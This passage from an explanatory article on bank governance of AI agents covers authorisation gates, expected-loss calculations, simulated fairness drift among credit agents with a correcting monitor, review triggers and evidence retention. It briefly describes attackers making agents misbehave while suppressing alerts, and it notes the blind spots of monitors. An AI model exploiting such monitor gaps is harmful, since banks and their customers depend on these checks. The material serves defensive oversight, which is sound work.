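A bank can cause a similar change itself by rearranging its agents. Han compared a single agent with a chain of ten, all using the same small language model at temperature zero. Each arrangement made the same decisions every time it ran, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Switching between them would have involved no new model version or permission to alert anyone.

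Responsibility for vendors' updates is also unsettled. According to ABA Banking Journal, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said in 2024 that companies using AI bore most of the responsibility when it went wrong. He suggested that they share it with providers, as is done in cloud computing. For a payment agent, the vendor might be responsible for announcing each update and the bank for retesting the agent before letting the new version make payments.

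### Permitted decisions that are unfair in total

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI laboratory but speak for themselves, simulated 200 credit-decision components. The applicants came from two groups with the same true creditworthiness, but one group had thin credit files, so the components' estimates for it were less certain.

Each component lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty:

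adjusted score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures how cautious the component is. Suppose two applicants each have an estimate of 0.60, but the uncertainty is 0.30 for the one with a full file and 0.65 for the one with a thin file. If λ is 0.3, their adjusted scores are 0.51 and about 0.41, and a lender with a cutoff of 0.40 approves both. If λ rises to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.45 and about 0.28, and the lender rejects the applicant with the thin file.

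The local fairness check required each component to give the same decision to applicants with the same adjusted score, and every component passed every time. But all the components responded to a shared signal about loan losses, which made them more cautious over 400 rounds. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41.

The researchers then added a monitor of the overall gap. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

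The simulation gave the monitor direct access to the true gap, while a real bank may have poor data on which group an applicant belongs to. It also left out the cost of intervening. The rising caution was built into the simulation, so the 41 points do not estimate what would happen at a bank. A single credit model with the same penalty for uncertainty would also reject more people with thin files, so the unfairness does not depend on having many agents. The local check failed because it compared applicants after the penalty.

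The example shows why somebody has to check the components' combined results. An authorisation gate would allow each of these decisions, because every component is entitled to approve or reject a loan. Validators could find the gap by comparing approval rates between groups, but only if they tested the components together and repeated the test as the components became more cautious.

The same researchers also tested a broader monitor, which compares the current mix of a system's actions with the mix the bank expects. In a second simulation, its median warning came 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. The researchers designed the drift to begin among harmless actions, so the broader monitor was bound to have an advantage. It can miss harm that doesn't change the mix.

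### Putting error rates and gates in one calculation

A bank can compare a better model with a better gate by estimating how much money each would save:

expected loss = error rate × number of actions × average loss per error

Suppose agents make 10,000 payments a day, 0.1% of them are wrong, and each error costs an average of £1,000. The expected loss is then £10,000 a day from ten errors. Halving the model's error rate would reduce that loss to £5,000, while a gate that stops 80% of the original errors would reduce it to £2,000, provided the errors it stops cost the average amount.

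On these figures the gate is the better purchase, but the 80% depends on how many errors break one of its rules. The gate can stop eight of the ten daily errors if those eight exceed a limit or name an unlisted supplier, but it stops none if all ten are misread amounts below the limit. A vendor's update to the model can therefore change the 80% even if the gate stays the same, because it can change the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

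The bank also can't easily predict what it gains by buying both. Suppose the gate stops eight of the ten errors, and a new model then eliminates five of the ten. If all five are among the eight that the gate stops, the expected loss stays at £2,000. If the five include the two that the gate misses, the loss falls to zero. A bank that assumed the two controls worked independently would expect a loss of £1,000. Model developers would help most by concentrating on errors that the gate cannot recognise, such as a payment to the wrong listed supplier.

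Because errors differ in size, the bank should measure the share of losses a gate prevents as well as the share of errors it stops. If eight errors cost £100 each and two cost £4,600 each, the total loss is £10,000. A gate that stopped only the eight small errors would stop 80% of errors but prevent only 8% of the losses, leaving £9,200.

The cost of false blocks should be counted too. If the gate stops 2% of the 9,990 correct payments and each block takes £5 of staff time, false blocks cost about £1,000 a day. The gate would still be worth having, but a stricter one that stopped 20% would cost about £10,000 a day, as much as the errors.

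### The comparison with credit risk

Lenders use a similar formula, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt lost in a default, times the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, adapt it to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much an action can reach, such as the number of accounts or records. Severity depends on whether the bank can undo the damage. It equals the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the probability that the bank detects the harm in time and then repairs it. Suppose the bank notices half of its mistaken payments in time and recovers the money in 60% of those cases. Then ψ is 0.3, and an £18,400 mistake costs £12,880 on average.

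The comparison is most useful as a warning against multiplying averages. An attacker can make an agent misbehave more often, suppress the alerts and gain access to more accounts at the same time. Suppose that on 97% of days the error rate is 0.1% and an error costs £1,000, but on the other 3% an attack raises these figures to 1% and £10,000. Averaged across days, the error rate is 0.127% and the cost of an error is £1,270. Multiplying these averages by 10,000 payments a day gives an expected daily loss of about £16,100, but the true figure is £39,700 because the high error rates and the expensive errors occur on the same days.

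In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the numbers for illustration, so a bank would have to estimate its own.

Expected loss also does not distinguish frequent small errors from a rare disaster. Ten errors of £1,000 every day give an expected loss of £10,000 a day. The expected loss is the same if a faulty update makes all 10,000 payments wrong on one day in a thousand and loses £10 million. A slightly better model might help with the first problem, but the second calls for a daily limit that applies to all the agents together.

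Nagaraj and Lee argue that banks have no equivalent of capital for the harms AI agents cause. A bank can hold capital against bad loans because money can cover the loss later, but no reserve can make leaked customer data secret again. The argument is stronger for data than for payments, since a bank can reimburse a client for a mistaken payment.

They also prove that only prevention can satisfy a strict limit on irreversible harm. The proof assumes that human review cannot intercept an irreversible action, but it can in a bank where a clerk must approve each payment before it goes out. The practical lesson is therefore only that irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen.

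### Who owns and tests the gate

Several people share responsibility for an authorisation gate. The client chooses the payment limit, programmers write the rules, the payments team handles escalated requests, and another department may maintain the supplier list. If the gate lets through a bad payment, each can blame somebody else.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would make the business responsible and accountable for an agent's authority, and have it consult risk, compliance and legal staff. That gives those staff less power than many validators, who can send a model back to its developers. If a manager who wants invoices paid quickly can raise the agent's limit after only consulting the risk department, the limit will probably go up over time. The risk department should be able to refuse such changes for agents that move money.

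*Agentic AI risk management in banking* (2026), from Backbase, which sells software for controlling agents, proposes that one named business owner accept the remaining risk in writing. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored account of a roundtable Risk.net held with Cisco in June 2026, reports that participants were more sceptical and warned that a single owner often has little control over the outcome. A named owner still seems useful, provided that person can suspend the agent without first asking the technology department.

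Confirming that a gate refuses a £25,001 payment shows that the rule works as written, but not whether it stops the mistakes this agent makes. To test that, the bank could collect wrong payment requests from past operations, including those the gate allowed, and run them through the gate again, mixed with correct ones. If the gate stops 32 of 40 known errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The estimate would be too high if the gate had also allowed errors that nobody noticed. With ten such errors, it would have stopped 32 of 50, or 64%.

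The test should also include a failure halfway through a task. Suppose the payment system goes down after the agent has paid three of five invoices. The bank needs to know whether the agent will pay the other two later, pay all five again or wait for a person. The roundtable participants wanted firms to test this rather than assume the answer.

Someone who did not set the limits or write the rules should run these tests. If a bank's validators don't cover simple rules, an operational-risk specialist or an independent software tester could run them, and the validators could help choose realistic errors.

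### When to review an agent again

Han wants a bank to renew an agent's authority whenever the system changes materially, instead of waiting for an annual review. The triggers include a new version of the underlying model, a new arrangement of agents, and a provider's decision to withdraw a setting that the bank needs to repeat a decision. Han's list leaves out changes to the permissions themselves, which matter at least as much. A fuller list might look like this:

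| Change | What it can alter | What to check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or arrangement of agents | The error rate and the kinds of error | Rerun past cases; retest the gate on the new errors |
| New tool, account or data source | What a mistake or an attacker can reach | Test the new access alone and in combination with other agents' access |
| Higher payment limit | The average loss per error | Recalculate the expected loss |
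| Much higher volume | The number of errors and the time for human review | Check that staff can still review what the gate escalates |
| New gate rule or data source | The share of errors stopped | Replay past errors and genuine requests |

Most of these checks can run automatically, and a person need only review the results that have changed. But the bank should not judge an update only by whether the agent gives consistent answers. In another of Han's tests, a small language model at temperature zero gave identical answers every time to 32 real credit applications. It would have scored perfectly on repeatability, even though it approved all 32, including 12 that an earlier credit model had denied.

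To review a decision after a complaint or an examiner's question, a bank also needs evidence from the time of the decision. Han trained a simple credit model on 5,808 past applications and then retrained it on 7,745. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, with an AUC of about 0.79 each, but produced different decisions in 23 of 1,937 test cases. One applicant had a risk score of 0.558 under the old version, just above the 0.55 threshold for refusal. The new version gave a score of 0.549 and would have referred the case for review. A bank that had kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal, and any explanation based on that version would describe a different decision.

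Han therefore wants banks to keep an executable bundle of evidence for agents' decisions. It would contain the model, its settings, the exact data its tools returned, the messages between agents and the thresholds in force. For a mistaken invoice payment, the bank would also need the invoice and the supplier list as they were that day. Outside providers rarely release their models. If a provider won't supply what the bank needs, Han suggests running a model locally or delegating less to the agent.

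Running a weaker model locally just to preserve evidence could cause more errors. For payments, a partial alternative is to rerun the gate's decision from the bank's records. This would show why the gate allowed the £18,400 payment, even if nobody could reproduce the agent's reading of the invoice. That may be enough for a payment, where the invoice itself shows the mistake, but it is less satisfactory for a loan refusal, because the applicant wants to know the reason.

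### Three places to put the responsibility

Banks could extend model-risk management to agents. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 regulates your models not your AI agents* recommends that banks apply principles such as inventory, monitoring and independent review to agents without waiting for regulators. CIMCON sells software for this work. *Agent Risk Management*, a practitioner's blog post, makes a similar case from the old guidance, SR 11-7, under which banks were expected to check that a model's design was sound and its results supported its use, and to monitor it over time. These checks suit an agent if they cover its tools, permissions and human checkpoints as well as the model.

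The strongest reason to choose model-risk staff is that they already have a tradition of independently challenging systems before they go live. A piece in American Banker argued that examiners will still ask what a bank's effective challenge of its agents consists of. But many validators are statisticians who know how to estimate an error rate and may never have tested whether a revoked credential still works. They would also have to review simple programs that estimate nothing.

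Operational-risk and access-control teams already deal with permissions, incidents, vendors and recovery. According to the same blog post, many agent failures are likely to look like operational failures, such as an instruction sent to the wrong system or a workflow that starts too early. The OCC's decision to keep AI within existing risk categories also leaves room for this option. Its weakness is that an access review normally covers whether the agent should be able to pay from an account, but not whether it will misread one invoice in a thousand or one in fifty. That error rate should affect how large a payment the agent may make.

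A joint function would bring both kinds of specialist together. Under Backbase's lighter proposal, the two departments stay separate but have to exchange their findings. Model-risk staff report the model's weaknesses, and operational-risk staff use these to set permissions and escalation rules. When an incident reveals an unexpected weakness, the information goes back to the model-risk staff. A joint committee could become one more approval step, where each side wrongly assumes the other has done the testing.

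None of these sources compares the three arrangements in practice, so the choice rests on argument. A new department seems unnecessary for agents that only summarise documents. For agents that can move money, change access rights or make promises to customers, a joint review seems best, because neither team can calculate the expected loss alone. In the earlier example, model-risk staff would supply the error rate of 0.1%, and operational-risk staff would measure how many of those errors the gate stops. The business owner would then have to accept in writing an expected loss of £2,000 a day, pay for better controls or lower the agent's limit.
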